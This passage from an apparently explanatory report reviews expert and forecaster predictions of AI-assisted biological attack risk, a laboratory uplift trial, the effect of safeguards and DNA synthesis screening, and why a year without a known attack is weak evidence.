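These participants also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial. The virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The experienced forecasters expected 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Participants in the first survey had underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Both mistakes would make sense if people expected knowledge and practical success to increase together.

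Parry and colleagues then gave the participants the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

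The first group of experts also thought protective measures would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if the best models stayed closed and had safeguards against jailbreaks, and if DNA synthesis screening became mandatory. Neither measure was fully in place in 2026. Developers were still releasing capable open-weight models, and US law did not require screening. Amodei cited an MIT test in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that screening should have caught.

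In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from June 2026, the median expert gave a much higher chance, 62%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such events could include cyberattacks and accidents, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk from biological weapons.

### A year without a known attack

No AI-assisted biological attack was known to have taken place by the end of the forecast period. The closest case was the doctor arrested in Gujarat, whom police accused only of preparing an attack. The lack of a known attack doesn't settle whether Amodei was right, because he forecast what models might make possible, and people may have an ability without using it. His forecast also applied to a world without safeguards, but the most capable models had them.

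Even without those complications, a year without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is weak evidence on Righetti's figures. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were still 0.15%, the chance of a year without one would be 99.85%. If AI had already raised the yearly chance to 1.0%, the chance of a year without one would still be 99%. It would take about 80 such years in a row to double the odds that the lower figure is right rather than the higher one. Smaller attacks and failed attempts would provide evidence sooner, but the authorities may keep some of them secret and never learn of others.

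Amodei says the best objection to his argument, which he has seldom heard, is that potential attackers may lack a motive. They may fear infecting themselves or not have the patience for months of work. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they became widely possible, but he worries that, among millions of people over several years, somebody would eventually try.

An attack alone would not prove the forecast right. Investigators would have to find out whether the attacker had used an AI model, whether the model's safeguards had failed or never existed, and whether the attacker could have succeeded with just a search engine and a textbook.
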